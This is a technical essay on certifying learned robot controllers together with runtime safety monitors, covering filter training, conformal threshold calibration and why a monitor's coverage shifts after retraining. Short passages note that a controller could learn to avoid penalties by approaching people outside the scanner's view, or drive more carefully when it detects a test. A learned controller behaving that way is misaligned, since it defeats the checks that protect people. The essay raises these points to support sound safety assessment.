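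The safety reward seems to account for most of the reduced dependence on the filter. In tests with the filter off, policies trained with the reward alone succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time, and adding the filter during training raised this only to 92.7 per cent, a difference within chance for 1,000 layouts. The filter helped more when the researchers trained and tested with random disturbances, raising the success rate from 87.6 per cent with the reward alone to 91.7 per cent with both. It also prevented collisions during training, which matters if some of the training happens on a real robot.

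For certification, the warehouse robot should keep its filter, although Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot trained this way can do without one. Their humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre stairs without the filter, but in their navigation test, switching it off raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. Without the filter, the safety case would also have to rely on the network again. The training is valuable because it makes demands on the monitor rarer, but the monitor still has to handle those that remain.

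Wu and colleagues use no penalty, arguing that a policy trained with a filter learns by itself to avoid unnecessary overrides because they interfere with winning. That is plausible for their game, but none of their tests ran this policy with the filter off. The overrides in the navigation task seem to have hindered the robot little, since the filter-only policy nearly always reached its goal. Dependence on the monitor is probably worst where interventions are smooth and hinder the task little. A warehouse monitor that stops the robot and makes it wait already imposes a penalty in lost time, while a filter that gently slows the robot may not.

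Penalties also have the drawback of teaching the network exactly where the threshold is, as happened with the 2-metre threshold in the first example. With the 2.48-metre threshold, passing people at full speed just outside it would be unpleasant for them, but the monitor's contract would cover it. Engineers should therefore penalise interventions only if the threshold doesn't rely on how an earlier network drove.

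The penalty should also use the simulator's true distances. If it uses the scanner's readings, the network can avoid the penalty by approaching people where the scanner doesn't detect them.

### Learning the filter and the controller together

For a humanoid with 29 joints, nobody can write down the recoverable set, so researchers learn the filter as well. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains three main parts side by side. The safety critic, a network, estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then does its best to avoid harm. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping that estimate below a limit. The task policy acts through the filter and earns only the task reward. The critic and the filter also train on the policy's runs, so a different policy would have produced a somewhat different filter.

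When the humanoid walked in simulation near areas representing people, 99.95 per cent of 4,096 runs were safe, compared with 80.37 per cent without a filter. The robot earned 97 per cent as much reward as it did without one. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal safety guarantee.

They also tested whether the filter works with another policy by freezing a finished filter and training a new policy through it on two simpler tasks. In one, an object accelerates to the left or right and must stay between two limits. In the other, a car drives in circles. They trained each variant three times.

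| Variant | Object: safe runs | Object: reward | Car: safe runs | Car: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy learned together | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 |
| New policy trained through the frozen filter | 99.98% | −221.1 | 100% | 18.5 |
| Learned together, but the policy does not train through the filter | 97.5% | −230.5 | 98.4% | 9.0 |

In the second row, the frozen filter worked almost as well with a policy that had played no part in its training, which is encouraging for reuse. But this policy had learned the same task by the same method and through the same filter, so it probably proposed similar actions. The third row is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety fell because the policy's unsafe proposals filled the filter's training data and made a good filter harder to learn. None of these variants tests a frozen filter with a policy that had never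 trained with it, which is the test an assessor would want to see.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) links the filter and the policy even more closely. The method repeatedly learns a model of the robot from recorded data, trains a filter inside the model, and then trains a policy that collects more data under this filter. The filter has to avoid both accidents and states where the model is uncertain, so it becomes less restrictive as the data grow. On two simulated robots, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with other methods.

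To save computation, the filter trains mainly on the latest policy's actions, with random variations, and on purely random actions. It should therefore be most accurate in the situations that policy gets into. In practice, its guarantee is specific to that controller, even though the definition of a good filter covers every policy. That definition requires safety only with high probability and for a limited time, because disturbances can be of any size.

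For a complicated robot, learning the controller and the filter together may be the only option. The team should then freeze the filter before collecting evidence and, if possible, add a simple monitor beneath it that doesn't depend on the controller. In the warehouse, a learned filter could steer the robot smoothly around people, while their safety would still depend on the laser scanner and the brakes.

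### Turning alarms into training data

Every alarm marks a situation that the network handled badly, or that the monitor judged wrongly, so alarms make useful training data. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, automate their use for a policy with a neural certificate, here a learned barrier function:

1. The policy runs from many random starting states.
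2. The monitor flags every state that is unsafe or in which the certificate violates one of its conditions.
3. The program retrains the policy and the certificate on the flagged states.
4. The cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations.

One test of the method used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Before retraining, the drone avoided unsafe states 93.99 per cent of the time. Retraining on 878 states flagged by a monitor that checked only for unsafe states raised this to 96.61 per cent. Retraining instead on states flagged by a monitor that also checked the certificate raised it to 99.13 per cent with only 548 states, so violations of the certificate seem particularly useful for training.

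A controller that is safe 99.13 per cent of the time is still unsafe for about one second of a two-minute flight. The certificate's condition on how fast the safety margin may shrink held 90.7 per cent of the time, up from 45.4 per cent. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove safety. Yu and colleagues say their method can't guarantee a correct policy, and recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

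This loop weakens the monitor as independent evidence. The loop ends when the alarms stop, so a lack of alarms afterwards shows mainly that the training met its target. Retraining can also stop an alarm by changing the certificate without improving the policy. In a second experiment, with a ship, Yu and colleagues retrained only the certificate, and the number of violations fell sharply although the policy had not changed. That was a legitimate repair of a poor certificate, but someone who only counted alarms could have mistaken it for safer steering.

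The loop also can't repair failures that the monitor misses. In the first warehouse example, the monitor missed ten of 200 demands. If retraining on the 190 alarms removes 180 of those demands but none of the missed ones, 20 demands remain, the same ten still cause accidents, and coverage falls from 95 to 50 per cent.

The warehouse team can still use alarms to retrain the network as long as it doesn't change the monitor. It then needs fresh test scenes to measure the new demand rate and coverage, and alarms from those scenes must never be used for training. If the team also retrains the monitor, it needs new evidence for both the network and the monitor.

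### A procedure for the warehouse team

1. **Fix the monitor first.** Take the threshold and the fallback from the specification, and give them a version number. Nothing in the training may change them.
2. **Train with this monitor active and penalise unsafe requests.** Add the monitor afterwards only if nobody can retrain the network, and expect more stops. Learn the two together only if nobody can specify an adequate filter by hand.
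3. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** One network may depend on the monitor much more than another with the same settings.
4. **Log every run.** For each control step, record the network's request, the command that the robot carried out, the monitor's reading and the true distance in the simulator. For each run, record the seed, the versions of the network and the monitor, and whether any of its data went into training.
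5. **Switch the monitor off in simulation.** Run the finished network twice through the same scenes, with the same starting positions and the same plans for the simulated people, once with the monitor on and once with it off. The scenes must not come from the training data.

In the run with the monitor off, the monitor's program should keep running in the background so that the log shows when it would have intervened. The network must receive its usual kinds of input, including the status signal, which should report that the network's commands are reaching the motors. Otherwise the network might detect the test and drive more carefully than it would if the monitor failed unnoticed. In some runs, the monitor should also be switched off halfway through, because a real failure may occur when the robot is already moving fast near somebody.

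The earlier calculation allowed one demand per 1,000 hours, so the limit for scenes that represent 20,000 hours of work is 20 collisions with the monitor off. Suppose the old network causes 15 and the new one 120, while neither causes any with the monitor on. The new network then creates a demand every 167 hours. If the monitor still fails once in 10,000 demands, the robot will have an accident about every 1.7 million hours, although the owner asked for ten million.

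The log can help the team decide what to change. If most collisions begin with a request that the monitor would have blocked, a larger penalty may help. If the network mostly fails after the robot has crossed the threshold, it probably had too little training in that region. The team could then start some simulated training runs beyond the threshold with the monitor off, and repeat the whole test with the new network.

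## Setting a threshold when the controller depends on it

The warehouse team could fix its 2.48-metre threshold before training because it could calculate the number from the brakes and people's walking speed. No such formula exists for a failure detector's score, or for the error in a learned model of how the robot moves. Engineers have to calibrate those thresholds, using recorded runs to set them so that a stated error rate holds. The standard method can work with a few dozen runs, but it assumes the robot will later behave as it did in those runs. If the threshold affects how the robot drives, setting it can make that assumption false.

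### Split conformal calibration

Suppose the team adds a detector that scores how unusual the camera images are. It should stop no more than 5 per cent of the deliveries that would have succeeded. The finished network makes 99 successful deliveries, and the team records the highest score in each. Split conformal calibration sorts these n scores and uses the kth smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

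Here α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05 and n = 99, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95. The threshold is therefore the 95th smallest score, and the robot stops when a later score exceeds it.

If the next successful delivery resembles the first 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5 per cent. This argument works for any score, so even a useless detector that produced random numbers would have the same limit on false alarms.

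Under this rule, an error rate of 5 per cent needs at least 19 runs. With only 18, k is 19, but there is no 19th score, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

"Resembles" here means that the runs are exchangeable, that is, every order of the 100 runs is equally probable. Deliveries are exchangeable if they are independent and made by the same robot under the same conditions, but not if the lighting changes or the team retrains the network partway through.

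The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 deliveries that the team might have recorded. In nine out of ten such sets, the true rate lies between about 2 and 9 per cent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that holds, with a chosen confidence 1 − δ, for the set actually recorded. The rule replaces α with the smaller value α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For an error rate of 5 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, the team would need at least 600 runs, and with exactly 600 it would have to use the highest score as the threshold.

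### False alarms and missed failures

As with Agia's detector, the threshold limits only false alarms, because every calibration run was a success. The 99 scores contain no information about how high the score rises when the robot is about to drop a parcel. If it hardly rises, the detector misses every dropped parcel and still meets its 5 per cent limit.

To limit missed failures, the team would need recorded failures. With 99 simulated failures, it could set the threshold at the fifth smallest score, and the monitor would miss about 5 per cent of similar failures. But this would not limit false alarms, and a retrained network might fail in ways that produce different scores.

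*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that needs no recorded failures. It combines two scores. For the first, a small network learns from images of successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The score is its error, which is larger on unfamiliar images. For the second, the robot's policy generates many action sequences from the same image, and FIPER measures their entropy, or how widely they scatter. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side should produce two tight groups of sequences, while an uncertain robot's sequences are spread out. FIPER adds up each score over the most recent time steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

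Römer and colleagues prove that a successful run that resembles the calibration runs raises a false alarm with probability at most α. Requiring both scores to trigger before raising an alarm preserves this limit, because the combination can raise a false alarm only when each score does. If either score were enough, the limit would be 2α.

They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table averages the results over the tasks and over target error rates from 1 to 10 per cent.

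| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores | Band around the average run | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores | Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score | Band around the average run | 98% | 82% |
| Either score | Set separately for each time step | 100% | 95% |

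The version that predicted 91 per cent of failures therefore also flagged 35 per cent of the successful runs, and the proof does not cover its threshold. If 5 per cent of successful runs exceed a threshold at each time step, more than 5 per cent will exceed it at least once during the run. The constant threshold avoids this problem by using each run's highest score, as the warehouse team did. The band varies over time, but its calibration also treats each run as a whole.

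Even the thresholds that the proof covers flagged 13 and 16 per cent of successful runs, although no target was above 10 per cent. The constant threshold flagged 57 per cent when either score could raise an alarm, although the limit would be 20 per cent if the test runs resembled the calibration runs. One likely reason is that the researchers changed the sizes and positions of objects in some test runs, so those runs differed from the calibration runs. They also trained the image score on the calibration runs, which lowers the scores of those runs and therefore the threshold. On the real tasks, ten runs were too few in any case, because by the rule above they cannot support an error rate below one in eleven, or 9.1 per cent.

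Performance also varied between tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was 66 per cent for sorting blocks and 96 per cent for Agia's recordings of a robot pushing a chair.

More recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that these models are too slow to generate in real time the 32 action sequences per image that a score like FIPER's entropy requires. Their detector needs only one sequence per image. It measures how far the model's internal features are from those on its training data and, like Agia's detector, how consistent successive action sequences are.

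VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, a team could calibrate each score at 2.5 per cent, which takes at least 39 runs instead of 19.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector with two models on the same six real tasks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The area was 0.93 with one model and 0.63 with the other on a task with cups, and 0.91 and 0.68 on a task with a drawer. Part of the gap may reflect how often each model fails, because this measure depends on the failure rate. Still, a team that replaced its model could not assume that the detector would work as well as before. The areas also summarise performance across all possible thresholds, so they don't show whether errors stay within the target rate at a calibrated threshold.

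### How a threshold changes its own data

A detector that only stops the robot doesn't invalidate its own calibration. The robot drives exactly as it would without the detector until the first alarm, so the same number of runs reach the threshold. The team has to recalibrate after retraining the network, but not after setting the threshold.

With a safety filter, the threshold can affect every command. The control-barrier filter described earlier requires dh/dt ≥ −γh, where h is the safety margin, and it uses a model of the robot to predict dh/dt. If h is a distance and the model's speeds can be wrong by up to r, the filter has to demand more:

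predicted dh/dt ≥ −γh + r.

The team could calibrate r from the largest model error in each run, but a filter with a larger r brakes the robot earlier and steers it along other paths, where the model may be less accurate. The choice of r therefore affects the errors used to set it, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a circular dependence. The conformal guarantee holds for a filter only if that same filter was running during calibration, but the team can't build the filter until they know r. The 2-metre threshold in the first warehouse example had the same problem.

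### An error allowance that causes the accident

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which every calibration run is safe, but every run is unsafe once the filter uses the calibrated r. A vehicle starts at a random point between 0 and 1 on a line and must not go below position x = 0. In the model, the vehicle's velocity is the command u, but its actual velocity is −(1 + x)u, so it moves in the opposite direction, and faster. The model error is (2 + x)|u|.

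In each calibration run, the controller commands u = −0.3 for two seconds. The vehicle moves away from the edge, so every run is safe. The model error is largest at the end, when x is largest. This maximum is between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the starting point, and is at or below r = 1.34 in 90 per cent of runs.

The engineers now put r = 1.34 into the filter, with γ = 0.5. The filter requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, so it replaces −0.3 with a command between 0.84 and 1.34. The model predicts this will move the vehicle away from the edge, but the real vehicle drives towards it. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, so no run stays within the allowance of 1.34. In every run, the vehicle crosses the edge within about 0.63 seconds.

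The same filter with r = 0 would have kept every run safe, because it never commands more than zero. Repeated calibration would not help. Raising r by 0.1 raises the command near the edge by 0.1 and the model error by at least 0.2, so the error always exceeds the allowance.

The example proves that a correct calibration of one controller guarantees nothing about the filter built from it, although few real models are this bad and an engineer would probably notice one with the wrong sign.

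### Freezing the controller and recalibrating

The simplest remedy is to freeze the network, the filter and r together, then record fresh runs with this frozen version. The team uses these runs only to check r, not to change it. For an error rate of 10 per cent and a confidence of 90 per cent, the stricter rule requires the 196th smallest of 200 errors to be no larger than the frozen r.

If the check fails, the team has to choose a larger r, which creates a new version and requires another 200 runs. Because a team that keeps trying will eventually pass by luck, it should set a maximum number of attempts in advance and divide δ among them. With five attempts, each needs 98 per cent confidence for the whole procedure to reach 90 per cent.

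This is practical in simulation, but on a real robot each new version has to drive before anyone knows whether its r is large enough.

### An allowance for the next update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee for the next version of the policy before it has driven. They take the calibrated score q under the current version and add M, an upper limit on how much a run's score can rise when the policy changes. The sum q + M is valid for the next version.

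They calculate M as β_T × D, where D is the largest difference between the two versions' commands in any state and β_T bounds how strongly that difference can affect the model error within T seconds. β_T can grow exponentially with the length of the run, because a small difference in commands leads to a growing difference in position. If the deviation grows at a rate of 1 per second, the growth term e^T − 1 is 147 after five seconds and about 22,000 after ten. For a delivery that takes minutes, the allowance would be too large to be useful. The team could estimate β_T from data instead, but with less confidence in the result.

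The published algorithm also changes only r between versions. If the team retrains the network behind the filter, it has to limit that change too. The old and new networks can differ greatly in some states even when they usually agree.

The size of M depends on the new r, which in turn has to include M. To solve this, the researchers use a constant κ, which limits how much a score can change for each unit of change in r. The new value then satisfies

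r_new = q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

Suppose the warehouse filter uses r_old = 0.10 metres per second, fresh runs give q = 0.12, and κ is 0.3. Then r_new is (0.12 − 0.03)/0.7 = 0.129. If the runs give q = 0.08 instead, r_new is (0.08 + 0.03)/1.3 = 0.085. The team therefore raises r past q in the first case and lowers it only part of the way to q in the second.

Repeating this can lead to a fixed point, where r covers exactly the required share of the errors it causes. The formula works for κ below 1. For κ below 1/3, the researchers prove that r settles near the fixed point, with an error that depends on the number of runs per round. In the example with the reversed vehicle, κ would be at least 2. An assessor should ask where the value of κ came from, because the guarantee fails if that value is too low.

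### What happened in the case studies

In the main experiment, a simulated robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the model is least accurate close to them. The researchers ran 20 rounds with κ = 0.3, using 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs per round. At least 90 per cent of runs were supposed to stay within r. In the last round, the results were:

| Method | r | Runs with errors within r | Runs without a collision |
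|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for model error | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round, without M | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round, with M | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

An r only 6 per cent larger raised the result from 66.8 to 99.8 per cent. But all three calibrated filters avoided every collision, so losing the guarantee did no harm here. The filter is designed for an error that points straight at the obstacle, and most real errors probably pointed elsewhere.

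In a second experiment, the controller had to bring a pendulum to rest. All three methods gave r = 0.53 and succeeded in every test run, whereas only 36 per cent of runs succeeded without an allowance. The controller's behaviour hardly affected the model errors, so calibrating once was enough.

Simulated quadcopters that had to fly through a corridor of columns got stuck when r was calibrated only once, which gave a value of 0.67. With a large r, the quadcopters kept stopping abruptly, and their model predicted abrupt stops poorly. The resulting errors seemed to justify the large r. Repeated updates found a value at which the quadcopters consistently got through and kept their distance from the columns.

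The pendulum and quadcopter experiments used κ = 0.8 and κ = 0.6. The proof that r converges does not cover these values, although r did settle in practice. All three experiments allowed an error rate of 10 per cent, which is far too high for a filter that has to protect people.

### People who react to the robot

The same circularity arises when people react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around it, with a radius of perhaps 2 metres at first. After some cautious driving, the recorded paths may show that a smaller radius would be enough. But the smaller radius lets the car drive differently, and the pedestrian may then walk differently too. The method therefore recalibrates in every round and adds an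 allowance for how the pedestrian may react to the next plan.

It has to start with a radius that is already safe, and it assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes at most a proportionate change in the pedestrian's path. That assumption is doubtful when someone is deciding whether to cross. If the robot approaches slightly more slowly, a worker who would have waited may step out in front of it, and an allowance based on gradual reactions would be too small.

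### Limiting how far a new controller departs from a safe one

A team can also restrict the new controller itself. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy known to be safe enough and a new policy that promises better results. For each possible action, they cap the new policy's probability at β times the safe policy's probability, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one:

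π_β(action) ∝ min(π_new(action), β · π_safe(action)).

Suppose the safe warehouse network passes people slowly in 90 per cent of encounters and fast in 10 per cent, while the new one passes slowly in 20 per cent and fast in 80. According to the safe network's records, a slow pass leads to an unnecessary stop in 1 per cent of cases and a fast pass in 20 per cent. The cap then has these effects:

| β | Fast passes | Unnecessary stops per encounter |
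|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% (the safe network) | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 80% (the new network) | 16.2% |

If the owner accepts stops in 5 per cent of encounters, the team can use a β of about 0.5. The calculation only reweights the safe network's records, so the team doesn't have to run the new network. The actual method starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimated loss, plus a worst-case allowance for the next case, would exceed the limit α.

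The average loss is then at most α + max(α, B − α) · ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any single record. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the guaranteed limit is 6.9 per cent instead of 5. The proof assumes exact weights for the records, but these take too long to compute, so the experiments used estimates.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on computer tasks. In one task, a language model proposed sequences for a simplified version of protein design. Without the cap, over 80 per cent of its proposals soon violated the constraints. The cap kept violations under control, and when the limit was loose (above 60 per cent), the designs improved slightly because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another task, a program chose training examples from three datasets and kept violations to the 20 per cent limit while its predictions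 improved. One dataset describes a robot arm, but the program didn't control the arm.

Applying the method to a robot would be harder. It needs the probability of each action under both policies, which Römer and colleagues note is unknown for diffusion and flow-matching policies, two common types of robot controller. It also assumes the situations stay the same when the policy changes, but a robot's commands determine what its camera sees next. The team could treat a whole delivery as one action, but the ratio of the two policies' probabilities would then be a product over hundreds of steps and could become extremely large or small. The method seems better suited to occasional choices between a few options, such as which aisle to take. Its guarantee also applies only to the average over encounters, which makes sense for unnecessary stops but not for injuries.

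### Splitting the data

The team can't simply divide an old archive of runs into three parts. The training runs come from before the network was finished, but the runs for calibration and final assessment have to come from the finished version. A workable order is:

1. Use the first pool of runs for training and for every design choice, including the type of score, the number of time steps it covers, the error rate, and whether one score or both must raise the alarm.
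2. Freeze the network, the detector and any filter as one version.
3. Record new runs with this version. Before anybody looks at the scores, assign whole working days at random to calibration or final assessment. Never divide the time steps of one run between the two, because neighbouring steps are almost identical.
4. Calculate the threshold once from the calibration runs.
5. If the threshold changes the robot's commands, as r does in a filter, discard the assessment runs recorded so far and record new ones with the threshold in place.
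6. Assess the result once. Count false alarms among the successful runs and missed failures among the failed ones.

If the team changes anything after the last step, the assessment runs become training data, and the next version needs new ones.

A split leaks when information from one pool influences a decision that should have been independent of it. Römer and colleagues disclose two cases in their study. They trained the image score on the calibration runs, although they note that their proof requires separate runs. They also tried windows of 1 to 50 time steps and several types of threshold for each detector, and reported the settings that did best in the evaluation. They treated all detectors alike, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the figures are probably higher than they would be in a fresh test.

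An assessor can look for these signs of a leak:

- Successful runs in the final assessment have clearly higher scores than the calibration runs. The detector may have trained on the calibration runs.
- There are too many false alarms. With a 5 per cent threshold from 99 runs, about five of 100 fresh successful runs should raise one, and 15 or more would happen by chance less than once in 100 assessments.
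- The detector does much better in the final assessment than in its first weeks of work. Somebody may have chosen its settings with the assessment runs.
- The same delivery, simulated layout or random seed appears in two pools.
- The log shows training after the calibration date, or more than one final assessment of the same version.

New lighting or a rearranged warehouse can also raise the scores and cause false alarms. To tell whether such a change or a leak is the cause, the team can restore the calibration conditions and record another 20 or 30 successful runs with the same version. If the new runs still score clearly higher than the calibration runs, a leak is more likely.

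## Whether separate evidence adds up to a safe system

Suppose the warehouse team has measured how often the network would hit somebody with the monitor off and, in separate tests, what share of those collisions the monitor prevents. The owner wants to know the accident rate of the finished robot. For a fixed network and monitor, the team can multiply the collision rate by the share of collisions the monitor fails to prevent. This calculation goes wrong when the team retrains the network but keeps the monitor's old figure. To avoid that error, the team has to know more about the monitor than its measured coverage.

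### The product rule

The argument for certifying the two separately runs as follows:

1. With the monitor off, the network creates r demands per hour.
2. The monitor prevents the accident in a share c of those demands.
3. The monitor causes no accidents itself.
4. The robot therefore has r × (1 − c) accidents per hour.

This calculation is valid as long as both figures describe the same pair, because the conclusion follows from the definitions of r and c.

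After retraining, the team measures the new r, which takes little work, and multiplies it by the old 1 − c. This also assumes that the monitor prevents the same share of the new network's demands as it did of the old network's. That share may change, because coverage is an average over demands and the network determines which demands occur. The assumption is easy to overlook because coverage sounds like a property of the monitor, in the way that range is a property of the scanner.

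An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a warehouse without speed limits at blind corners, the monitor faces two types of demand. In type A, the network drives at somebody in plain view, and the monitor prevents 99 per cent of the collisions. In type B, the network takes a corner too fast and somebody steps out with hardly any room left to brake. Here the monitor prevents only 20 per cent. Retraining changes the demands in 10,000 hours like this:

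| | Type A | Type B | All demands | Accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 + 0.80 = 0.89 | 91% |
| New network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.01 + 1.60 = 1.61 | 46% |

The new network would have 3 collisions instead of 10 without a monitor, but accidents with the monitor rise by 81 per cent. This is because retraining removed eight type A demands, which prevents 0.08 accidents, and added one type B demand, which adds 0.80. An assessor who multiplied the new demand rate by the old failure share would expect 0.27 accidents, a sixth of the true figure.

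The pattern is plausible because developers train away frequent, obvious failures first, and a monitor's designers also think of those failures first.

### The simulated car

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this can happen with a real learning algorithm. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five points in its training, called checkpoints C1 to C5. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It is a conventional program that estimates the relative speed of obstacles from two consecutive laser scans and brakes when the distance becomes too short.

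Every version drove the same 2,400 scenarios. The researchers took 150 starting points, planned a route from each through 15 other places, and combined every route with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The easiest level, h0, has 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level h1 doubles the pedestrians, h2 doubles the vehicles, and h3 doubles both.

To measure coverage, the researchers had to know what would have happened without the monitor. They used a method of paired replay:

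1. The car drives a scenario with the monitor off until it crashes or arrives, and the simulator records everything the network does.
2. The simulator repeats the drive with the same actions while the monitor watches. Until two seconds before the crash, the monitor's alarms go into a log but do not brake the car, and they count as false alarms.
3. In the last two seconds, an alarm applies the brakes. If the car avoids the crash, the monitor gets credit for it.

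Driving each scenario again with the monitor on would have been misleading, because an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and nobody would have learned whether the monitor could cope with it. The researchers chose two seconds to suit the car's top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, the reaction time and the braking distance.

C2 and C5 crashed least often when they drove alone. The arrows in the table lead from C2 to C5:

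| Traffic | Crashes per km, monitor off | Coverage | Crashes per km, monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| h1 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| h2 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| h3 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At h2, C5 alone crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 alone, but when both had the monitor, C5 crashed 18 per cent more often. Averaged over the four levels, the car with C5 and the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Multiplying the crash rate of C5 alone by the share of crashes that the monitor had missed with C2 gives 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low. The monitor helped every version, but it helped C2 more because C2 made the kind of mistake that braking can correct.

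C3 and C4 both crashed more often than C2, with and without the monitor. An assessor who compared only the first and last versions, C1 and C5, would have missed this, because the monitored car was safer with C5 at every level.

The evidence that coverage fell is stronger than the evidence that accidents rose. Each version drove 600 trips per level, and a trip could contain only one crash, so at h2 the monitor missed at most 150 crashes with C2 and 240 with C5. With counts this small, an 18 per cent higher accident rate could still be chance. Accidents rose at all four levels, which makes chance less likely, but the levels share the same 150 routes.

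Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, and don't expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. Their car was immature and crashed every few kilometres. They trained it only once, so the study can't show how often training leads to such a reversal. In the replay, the monitor could also prevent accidents but never cause one. They suggest repeating the training many times, and ask whether using the monitor's alarms as training data would make the drop in coverage worse. They conclude that every change to the learned part requires a new assessment of the whole system.

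A monitor's coverage can drop without accidents increasing. With the robot arm trained by Guan and colleagues, the monitor missed a larger share of failures, but the number it missed fell. The team therefore has to measure whether the accident rate rose or fell.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) explained the mechanism twelve years before the simulation. Engineers already knew that two programs written independently for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so they could not simply multiply the programs' failure rates. The paper shows that the same difficulty arises with a program and a separate checker, although many people still multiplied the rates in that case because a checker is simple and works quite differently.

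Let x be a situation the robot may get into, θ(x) the probability that the network would cause an accident in it, and C(x) the probability that the monitor would then prevent it. Averaged over all the situations that occur in operation,

accidents per situation = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C),

where E is the average and Cov the covariance. The first term is the product rule. The covariance is positive if the network fails mostly where the monitor is strong, and negative if it fails mostly where the monitor is weak. Since nobody knows its sign in advance, leaving it out doesn't even give a safe upper or lower limit.

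Even a careful test team can overestimate a monitor's coverage without noticing. Suppose 90 per cent of the robot's encounters with people take place in open aisles and 10 per cent at corners. Without the monitor, a poor network would hit somebody in 1 of 1,000 encounters in the aisles and 20 of 1,000 at the corners. The team measures the monitor's coverage as 99 per cent in the aisles and 60 per cent at the corners, and weights the two figures by the number of encounters to get 95.1 per cent. In 100,000 encounters, the network creates 290 demands on the monitor, so the team expects 14 accidents. About 81 occur, because 200 of the demands arise at the corners, where the monitor misses 40 per cent of them. The true coverage is 72 per cent. The team should have weighted its figures by demands, but it can learn how many arise in each place only from this network's own failures.

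Popov and Strigini also show that the only controller improvements that can't make the whole system worse are those that remove some failures and add none. An ordinary bug fix may come close to this, but even a fix can remove an error that the checker always caught and introduce one that it misses. Retraining changes every weight in the network at once, so it is very hard to show that it added no failures.

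Coverage sometimes carries over. To find out how well a computer copes with cosmic radiation, engineers can expose it to much stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults then occur more often, but the proportion of each kind stays the same, so the measured coverage also applies in normal use. This stops being true if the radiation is so strong that a second fault occurs before the computer has recovered from the first. In the warehouse, the same reasoning would apply to an unchanged network that works a longer shift under the same conditions, but not to a retrained one, because there is no physical reason for the proportions to stay the same after retraining.

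### Adding up the types of demand

The obvious repair is to keep the types apart. If the network creates r₁ demands per hour of the first type, r₂ of the second and so on, and the monitor has a coverage of c₁, c₂ and so on for them, then

accident rate = r₁(1 − c₁) + r₂(1 − c₂) + …

After retraining, the team counts the demands of each type again and keeps the old coverage figures. In the blind-corner example, this gives the correct result of 1.61 accidents.

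This calculation assumes that retraining doesn't change the monitor's coverage within a type. Suppose the 20 per cent for type B came from a mixture. In a quarter of cases, the robot took the corner at moderate speed and the monitor prevented 80 per cent of the collisions. In the rest, the robot was going too fast for the monitor to prevent any. If the new network always goes too fast, coverage for type B falls to zero and there are 2.01 accidents instead of 1.61. The calculation also assumes that the list of types is complete, but a retrained network may fail in a way that isn't on the list.

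Type B demands cause nearly all the accidents, so the team has to count them accurately, but they are rare. At two per 10,000 hours, the team needs about 50,000 simulated hours to see ten of them.

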